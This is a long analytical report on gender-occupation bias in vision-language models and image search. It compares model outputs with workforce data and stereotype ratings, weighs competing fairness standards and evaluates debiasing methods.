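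The researchers conclude that CLIP's image encoder and PaliGemma2's text component are the more biased component of each model. However, PaliGemma2's text component has five times as many parameters as its image encoder, so training may be able to change more there. A second training method, which used a third of the data, left CLIP's gap at 29 points when applied to the image encoder and raised it to 37 when applied to the text encoder.

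*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* provides the evidence for the language layers in LLaVA-1.5. The researchers switched the gender named in the question, then partly restored one layer's original activations. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the change in the answer on the FACET photographs, and each visual layer for about 34%. These effects overlap, so they need not total 100%. On COCO, the figures were much closer, at 28% and 24%.

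This design favours the language layers because it changes only a word in the question. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder receives the picture but not the question, so its activations should be the same for both wordings and replacing them should do nothing. The reported 34% is therefore hard to explain as an effect of vision. The first language layer gives almost the same figure, which suggests that part of the effect appears wherever the researchers intervene.

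The results differed in other models. In InstructBLIP, the visual layers had almost no effect when the question named an occupation, but the largest effect when it didn't. The researchers also weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5 to test whether the most influential layers were the best places to reduce bias. They found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a layer's influence and the reduction in bias. They say their method shows where replacing activations shifts the output, not how bias arises.

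Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, blame associations in the language model for errors such as labelling a female guard as male. Making LLaVA's text depend more on the picture raised its fairness score on COCO from 0.67 to nearly 1, the best possible value. But this correction could work even if the bias began elsewhere, and LLaVA's uncorrected errors on COCO leaned towards labelling people as women, the opposite of the guard example.

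The location of the association varies across models and questions. The premise that a model learned it doesn't depend on locating it, because the vision and language halves both learn from data. The uncertainty about location matters for assistants because text could still be the source even if the association closely matched the photographs.

### Belief against workforce

Because people's beliefs about jobs follow the workforce closely, the informative jobs are those where the two differ. A regression uses all of them at once:

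score = a + b × workforce share + c × stereotype rating + error

The stereotype rating is people's average answer when asked how male or female a job seems. The coefficient c shows how the model's score changes with this rating among jobs with the same workforce share, and b shows how the score changes with workforce share among jobs with the same rating. If c is large and b is close to zero, the model's scores vary with what people believe about jobs rather than with who works in them. A general lean towards men lowers a, which is the same for every job.

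For example, suppose two occupations are each 50% female, but people rate one as 35% female and the other as 65%. If the model's figures are 38% and 61%, the ratings can explain the gap between those figures, but the workforce data can't.

The test also works in steps, which makes its logic easier to see:

1. Fit the model's scores to the workforce shares, and keep the residuals, the part of each score that the share doesn't predict.
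2. Fit the stereotype ratings to the workforce shares, and keep those residuals too.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals. A positive correlation means that jobs people consider more male than they are also score as more male than the workforce predicts.
4. Repeat with the shares and the ratings exchanged, to see whether the workforce explains anything that belief doesn't.

The test needs many jobs because people's beliefs correlate strongly with the actual workforce. In the 2015 survey by Kay and colleagues, the workforce explained about 72% of the variation in people's estimates, leaving 28% to distinguish belief from workforce. This makes the standard errors of b and c √(1 ÷ 0.28) = 1.9 times as large as they would be if the two were unrelated. To pass the usual 5% threshold, the correlation between residuals must exceed about 0.53 with 15 jobs, but only 0.19 with 106.

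The closest study to this test, *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), used models that write text. It matched BLS data on 106 occupations with ratings from a 2003 study by Kennison and Trofe, in which people rated jobs from 1 to 7 by how male they seemed. Ten language models each wrote 75 story openings for each job about a person who held it, and software inferred the main character's gender from the name.

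All ten models ordered the jobs more like the ratings than like the workforce data. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.65 with the ratings and 0.56 with the workforce data, so a typical model put about 82% of job pairs in the same order as the ratings and 78% in the same order as the workforce data. The difference between the two correlations was largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34) and smallest for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54).

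Chen and colleagues compared rankings and didn't run the regression, but their averages allow a rough version. A partial correlation measures how closely two things agree after allowing for a third:

partial correlation = (A − B × C) ÷ √[(1 − B²) × (1 − C²)]

In the formula for the partial correlation between models and ratings, A is their ordinary correlation, B is the correlation between models and workforce, and C is the correlation between ratings and workforce. The paper doesn't give C. If C is 0.65, the models' partial correlation is 0.44 with the ratings and 0.25 with the workforce. If C is 0.80, the partial correlations are 0.39 and 0.10. In both cases, the models correlate more strongly with the ratings after controlling for the workforce than with the workforce after controlling for the ratings.

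Two features of the data may favour the ratings over the workforce figures. "Writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one BLS figure, so the workforce data can't reproduce any difference the models make between them. The ratings are also about 20 years older than the workforce figures, so a model that learned from older text might match the ratings because they describe an older workforce.

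Common beliefs about jobs explain how the models' stories rank them by gender, but not the overall share of women in the stories. On average, people's ratings of the jobs are about 5 points more male than the workforce, while the models' stories are 14 to 29 points more female. The researchers suspect that training on instructions and human feedback caused the shift toward women, because GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. If so, a model can learn a departure from workforce data that has little to do with common beliefs about the job.

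No published study appears to have run the regression on a vision-language model, but most of the data for it exist. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 2,500 people which gender they associated with each of their categories, 685 of which have BLS figures. Girrbach and colleagues calculated CLIP scores for 2,261 categories from the same list. Combining the two datasets would give a workforce share, a human rating and a CLIP association score for hundreds of occupations.

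Women's share in the training photographs could be a third predictor. If adding it removed the effect of the ratings, the model would have learned the belief through the pictures, which is still a learned stereotype. Pictures also influence people's beliefs. In an experiment with 423 people, Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching for pictures of occupations left participants with stronger gender associations than searching for text about them. Ratings collected today partly reflect the same online pictures that models learn from.

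### "Cleaner" and "hairdresser"

In the study of 40 occupations, the association of "cleaner" with men departs from US workforce data only if the word means a maid rather than a janitor. Because it could mean either, the departure isn't established and can't be used as evidence of a learned stereotype. Repeating the test with "hotel maid" and "office janitor" would show whether the associations for these jobs differ from the workforce data.

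The ambiguous pictures of maids and cleaners are a stronger case. The four models that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested each gave one "female" answer in 60, and the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate has an upper limit of about 9%. That is far below even the share of janitors who are women, so the gap is real whether the pictures are compared with maids or janitors.

It is less certain that the gap reflects an association with the job, because the models may have responded to body shape, a uniform or heavy equipment. Redrawing the same figure with bed linen instead of a floor polisher would test whether the equipment matters. Many training captions containing "cleaner" are probably about vacuum cleaners and cleaning products, so the training data also need careful handling. The premise about what people believe requires separate ratings for maids and janitors. If people think of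 maids as women, a male answer for a picture of a maid goes against the stereotype. A male answer for a janitor agrees with the majority in that job, so only the size of the models' lean towards male answers could show a stereotype.

The result for hairdressers depends on the test. In the study of 40 occupations, the models linked the word "hairdresser" strongly with women, in line with the workforce. The departure appears only with ambiguous pictures. The gap from the workforce data in that test is far too large to be chance, and the job category in the data closely matches the occupation tested. But the models may have responded to other cues in the pictures, such as male bodies drawn by the image generator.

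Training photographs are unlikely to be the main reason Qwen2-VL departs from the workforce data on hairdressers. Women make up 92% of hairdressers, which is odds of 11.5 to 1. If Qwen2-VL always gave its most likely answer, its average probability of "female" is at most 56%, or odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is at least nine times lower. Men outnumber women by only 1.2 to 1 in LAION-400M, so a model that carried over this general surplus would still lean heavily female on hairdressers. To explain the gap, photographs of hairdressers would have to show a far smaller share of women than the workforce has, and the assistants' strong link between the word "hairdresser" and women suggests that they don't.

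The premise that people hold a matching belief about the job fails most clearly for "hairdresser". Most people presumably think of hairdressing as women's work, although a rating for the job would be better evidence than this assumption. That stereotype should push the answer towards "female", but the models leaned towards "male". The male default fits this result better than any stereotype about the job.

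## Whether a model ought to match the workforce

The workforce share describes who does a job now, but it doesn't settle whether a model should reproduce that share. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) found that text models showed the most bias in the jobs with the most lopsided workforces. The researchers treat this resemblance to the workforce as a problem to correct, but someone who wanted an accurate picture of the labour market might welcome it.

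In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of test. A descriptive test covers facts about the world, such as which racial group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020. A normative test covers what should happen, such as who should get a loan, and its designers have to state the values behind the right answer. A correlation test doesn't specify whether it is descriptive or normative. Their example is asking a model to complete "The woman worked as".

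Most tests of occupational associations are correlation tests. A prompt that makes a model guess the gender of a nurse whose face isn't shown doesn't indicate whether the answer should follow the workforce. The difference between the model's answers and the workforce share can still be measured, but it is an error only if the model is meant to match the workforce.

### Four possible standards

A model that matches the workforce gives anyone who sees many of its answers or pictures an accurate impression of a job's gender balance. The main objection is that the current balance partly reflects past discrimination and unequal access to training, and the model would show that balance to people who are still choosing a career.

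Showing equal numbers of women and men avoids suggesting that a job belongs to one gender, but it misinforms people about who does the job. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) mentions "diversity washing", which means signalling inclusivity without reflecting real proportions, and Google's Gemini drawing people of colour as Nazi soldiers. The Gemini case is a weak analogy for occupations, because it involved soldiers who never existed, whereas some electricians are women.

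Declining to guess gender is the most honest response when a picture doesn't show it. But declining can hide a model's gender associations without removing them, as with the models that wrote neutral descriptions but guessed "male" when forced to choose.

The fourth standard is to give the same answer about an individual whatever gender the picture shows. This protects people from being judged by their group, but the correct answers to some questions depend on gender. Wang and colleagues point out that the US military draft applies only to men, and that Claude wrongly described military fitness requirements as the same for both genders.

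The table applies the standards to three tasks. For illustration, it uses round numbers and assumes that a quarter of surgeons and 3% of electricians are women. Women are also a small minority of actual US electricians.

| Standard | Describe a masked surgeon | Return 100 pictures for "electrician" | Judge whether a pictured woman would suit a carpentry job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | "she" for a quarter of surgeons | 3 women | no clear meaning for one person |
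| Equal numbers | "she" for half of surgeons | 50 women | no clear meaning for one person |
| Decline to guess gender | "the surgeon" | only possible with pictures that hide gender | nothing to guess |
| Same answer for either gender | nothing to compare | no individual to judge | the answer a similar man would get |

### A masked surgeon

Matching the workforce works badly here, even when judged by accuracy. If a quarter of surgeons are women and the picture contains no clue to gender, a model that writes "she" for a random quarter of surgeons is wrong 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. Three quarters of the surgeons it calls "she" are men. Always writing "he" is wrong only 25% of the time, but every error misgenders a woman. Choosing "he" or "she" with equal probability is wrong half the time.

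When a picture doesn't show a surgeon's gender, "the surgeon" is accurate and leaves out nothing that the picture shows. Avoiding gender is harder in languages such as Spanish, which has different words for male and female surgeons, but a model can give both forms or prompt the user to choose. A model has less reason to avoid gendered words if the surgeon's gender is visible or the user has supplied it.

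### Search results for "electrician"

An image search returns a group of pictures, so the share of women in an occupation is at least the right kind of target. But even if results match that share on average, many users may see no women. If each picture independently has a 3% chance of showing a woman, a screen of 20 pictures will show none 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

Kay and colleagues describe image search designs that exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce, or move towards equal numbers. They don't recommend any of these designs, but their 2015 experiments measured some of the consequences. Of the 96 occupations they searched for, 45 had pictures clear enough to analyse. The 45% figure given earlier for women in an evenly split job has a 95% interval of 39% to 48%. The evidence that results exaggerated each job's majority was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06.

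To test what people prefer, the researchers made sets of eight pictures with different gender balances, including all men, all women, half and half, and the balance in the job's workforce. Participants chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and rated how well the set matched the job. They gave higher ratings to sets dominated by the job's majority gender and were more likely to choose a picture of that gender. For a job with an even split, they showed no significant preference for men or women.

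By a rough estimate from the published coefficients, raising women's share of the pictures of electricians from 3% to 50% would cut the odds of a higher rating by about two thirds, though the margin of error is wide. Some of this effect could come from the quality of the pictures. In a separate test, people rated pictures of a job's minority gender as less professional and more inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualised pictures of women that their search returned. The preference for the majority gender remained after they adjusted for these ratings, so better pictures might not remove it.

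The last experiment tested whether search results change beliefs. Participants estimated the percentage of women in a job, saw an altered set of results two weeks later, and estimated again. On average, the altered results determined about 7% of the second estimate. Going from 3% to 50% women in the pictures would therefore raise someone's estimate by about 3.3 percentage points (0.07 × 47). That is a small effect for one search, and the experiment didn't measure how long the change lasts or whether repeated searches add to it.

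Later studies mostly confirm that women are underrepresented in search results. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) collected new pictures for the same 96 occupations and found similar results. *An Image of Society* (2021) compared searches with the 2020 workforce and found that women made up 42% of the people pictured for a job split evenly between men and women. That figure is within the original study's interval, so it shows no clear improvement or decline.

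The claim that image searches exaggerate each job's majority has held up less well. *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Broderick and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, examined 105 jobs. Women were underrepresented overall, as in the other studies, making up 40% of the people pictured and 46% of the workforce. But one gender made up at least 80% of the workforce in 38% of jobs, and at least 80% of the people pictured in only 21% of jobs. Women were 9% of the plumbers in the pictures and 2% of real plumbers.

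That difference could come from errors in the software that labelled the pictures, which was right for 88% of a sample of search results. Suppose it mislabelled 12% of women and 12% of men, and the researchers didn't correct for this. A set of pictures with 2% women would then appear to have 0.02 × 88 + 0.98 × 12 = 13.5%, more than the reported 9%. The same calculation gives 16% for machinists and 17% for truck drivers, also more than the reported 11% and 15%, so the surplus of women in these trades may not exist.

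The strongest evidence for showing equal numbers of men and women comes from jobs that people know little about. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, showed 130 people in the US pictures of workers in four obscure trades, such as "peruker" (a wig-maker). Some sets had nine men for every woman and others had equal numbers. Participants thought a worker was more likely to be a woman in 31% of cases after seeing the mostly male sets and 58% after seeing the equal ones. After the equal sets, they were also more likely to choose a woman when asked to hire one of two candidates. The effect would probably be smaller for electricians, because people already have beliefs about them, as the 7% that Kay and colleagues found suggests.

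The best target depends on what the search is for. Someone researching the labour market needs the workforce share, while a school making a careers poster has good reason to show more women. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) propose letting users of image generators choose a target and then measuring the results against it. Their measure sums the squared differences between the target and actual proportions. If 10% of the electricians in a set are women, the error is 2 × 0.07² = 0.01 against the workforce share and 2 × 0.40² = 0.32 against equal numbers. Both figures describe the same pictures, so a study that reports only one should explain its choice. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared search results with both standards.

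For jobs split almost evenly between men and women, it hardly matters whether a model should match the workforce or show equal numbers of each. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce but only 1–18% of the scientists its image generators drew, so the generators fail both standards.

### A woman and a carpentry job

Women were 3.1% of US carpenters in 2023. That figure could reasonably be used to set the share of women in a search engine's results for "carpenter", but it would be wrong to judge whether a particular woman would suit the job by the same figure.

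By the earlier conversion formula, an employed woman is about 1/28 as likely as an employed man to be a carpenter. That ratio describes who has the job, which depends on training, recruitment, preferences and discrimination as well as ability. It does not imply that a woman who wants to be a carpenter is less likely to be good at it.

The question is harder when the group statistic is about ability. In an invented example, 30% of women and 60% of men could do a certain job, and a test gives the right result for 90% of people. Among women who pass, 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% can do the job. Among men who pass, the figure is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.04) = 93%. An employer who cared only about the average accuracy of hiring decisions would prefer a man to a woman with the same test result. The argument for treating them alike therefore rests partly on the moral claim that a capable woman should not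 lose a job because of other women's results.

US employment law takes this view. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but did not let the employer use it to set individual women's contributions. In its opinion, available on FindLaw, the Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify an individual it doesn't fit. But it did not object to insurers considering the make-up of a workforce when they estimate the total cost of a pension plan.

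Federal hiring guidelines in the eCFR, the online code of US regulations, also require employers to consider applicants' individual capacities and not characteristics attributed to their group. The guidelines don't directly govern what a model writes, but they become relevant if an employer uses the model to screen applicants.

A model can report the workforce share accurately without applying it to individuals. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests these two abilities separately, with questions about facts, such as which gender has the higher employment rate, and questions that call for a judgement about people in a described situation. The paper also proves a trade-off between accuracy and evenly spread answers. With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.47 out of 1 for evenness. But this limit applies when both scores come from the same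 answers, so a model could still report that 3.1% of carpenters are women and not use that figure when assessing an applicant.

Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. A photograph shows almost nothing about carpentry skills, so a model that answered "yes" for everyone would be consistent but unjustified. With only a photograph, the best answer is that the picture doesn't show whether the person would suit the job. If the model is given a work history or a test result, it should assess women and men with the same evidence equally.

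### Training models to give equal answers

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* tested several ways to reduce the bias in five of its 22 assistants. Except for prompting, the methods all used the same measure of error, or loss:

loss = |P(yes) − 0.5| + |P(no) − 0.5|

The loss is zero when the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each. This target is the same for carpenters and nurses, and for pictures of women and men, so it does not depend on workforce shares. The researchers trained the models on half of the occupations, skills and personality traits, and tested them on the other half.

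The table shows the average results for the five models. The third column gives the percentage of test occupations with a significant difference between women and men. The last three columns show the relative change in scores on three general tests of image understanding.

| Method | What it changes | Occupations with a difference | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 56% | – | – | – |
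| Prompting | adds an instruction not to judge people by gender or appearance | 41% | −11% | −3% | −4% |
| Prompt tuning | adds 20 learned vectors to the prompt | 15% | −59% | −57% | −22% |
| Pruning, 10% | removes a tenth of the language model | 33% | −35% | −17% | −19% |
| Pruning, 50% | removes half of the language model | 31% | −92% | −51% | −73% |
| Full fine-tuning | retrains the language model's main layers | 29% | −24% | −17% | −14% |
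| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | trains small additions to those layers | 38% | −10% | −14% | −5% |

Prompt tuning left the fewest differences, but it also badly damaged the models' general abilities. A model that can no longer follow a question will treat women and men alike, so the 15% may partly reflect that damage. Pruning did similar damage, and removing more of the model didn't reliably reduce the bias.

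The researchers recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, with full fine-tuning for a larger reduction in bias and low-rank fine-tuning for a smaller loss of ability. For occupations, the case for low-rank fine-tuning over prompting is weak, since it left differences in 38% of occupations and prompting left them in 41%. Its advantage is clearer for skills, where the figures were 22% and 40%.

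The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Full fine-tuning removed almost all the significant differences for occupations in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five. Both kinds of fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased.

Equal "yes" and "no" probabilities meet the standard of giving the same answer whatever the person's gender, but the standard doesn't require them. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 90% for both women and men already meets it, yet its loss is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so training would push it towards 50% for everyone. If a picture or prompt contained real evidence that someone was a skilled carpenter, the same target would teach the model to ignore it. A loss based on the gap between women and men would fit the standard better.

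The target doesn't encourage the model to decline either, because giving "yes" and "no" 50% each leaves no probability for "unsure". The researchers say that a single photograph can't show someone's skills, but they left "unsure" out of the target because models often gave it little probability already. Its probability sometimes rose anyway, which they attribute to shuffling the order of the options during training.

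Training that completely removed a model's occupational gender associations would also remove their correlation with the workforce. A study that used workforce shares as the target would then report that the training had made the model worse.

### Which country's workforce?

People use the same models around the world, and the gender balance of a job can vary greatly between countries. Women hold more than 60% of the seats in the lower house of Rwanda's parliament, but less than 30% in the US House of Representatives. A model that matched the US share of women among legislators would understate Rwanda's share by more than 30 percentage points.

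*Are Women Visible Enough Online?* compared Google image results for national legislatures with their actual membership. The difference was not significant for most legislatures. The image results underrepresented women in 20 cases, including the US Senate by about 6 points, and overrepresented them in 21. This kind of local comparison is unusually easy for legislatures, because their membership is public and a search for one usually names the country.

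Comparable figures are harder to find for ordinary jobs. Lam and colleagues also searched for jobs in 18 countries and found that women were 84% of the nurses pictured in Japanese results and 80% in British ones. They couldn't obtain matching workforce data for every country, so they drew no conclusion about over- or underrepresentation. Studies of a single country can avoid this problem. *Measuring Gender Inequalities of German Professions on Wikipedia* (2017) used German labour statistics and found that even the articles on majority-female professions had more pictures of men than of women.

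US figures are suitable for measuring how closely a model's associations follow the US workforce, but they are a poor target for a prompt that doesn't mention a country, because the user could be anywhere. A model could use local figures when the user's location is known, but the objection to matching the workforce would then be stronger in some places. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched for "person" in the main language of 52 countries and found a higher proportion of men in the results for countries with more gender inequality. If image searches for jobs matched each local workforce, people in the countries where women have the least access to a job would see the fewest pictures of women doing it.
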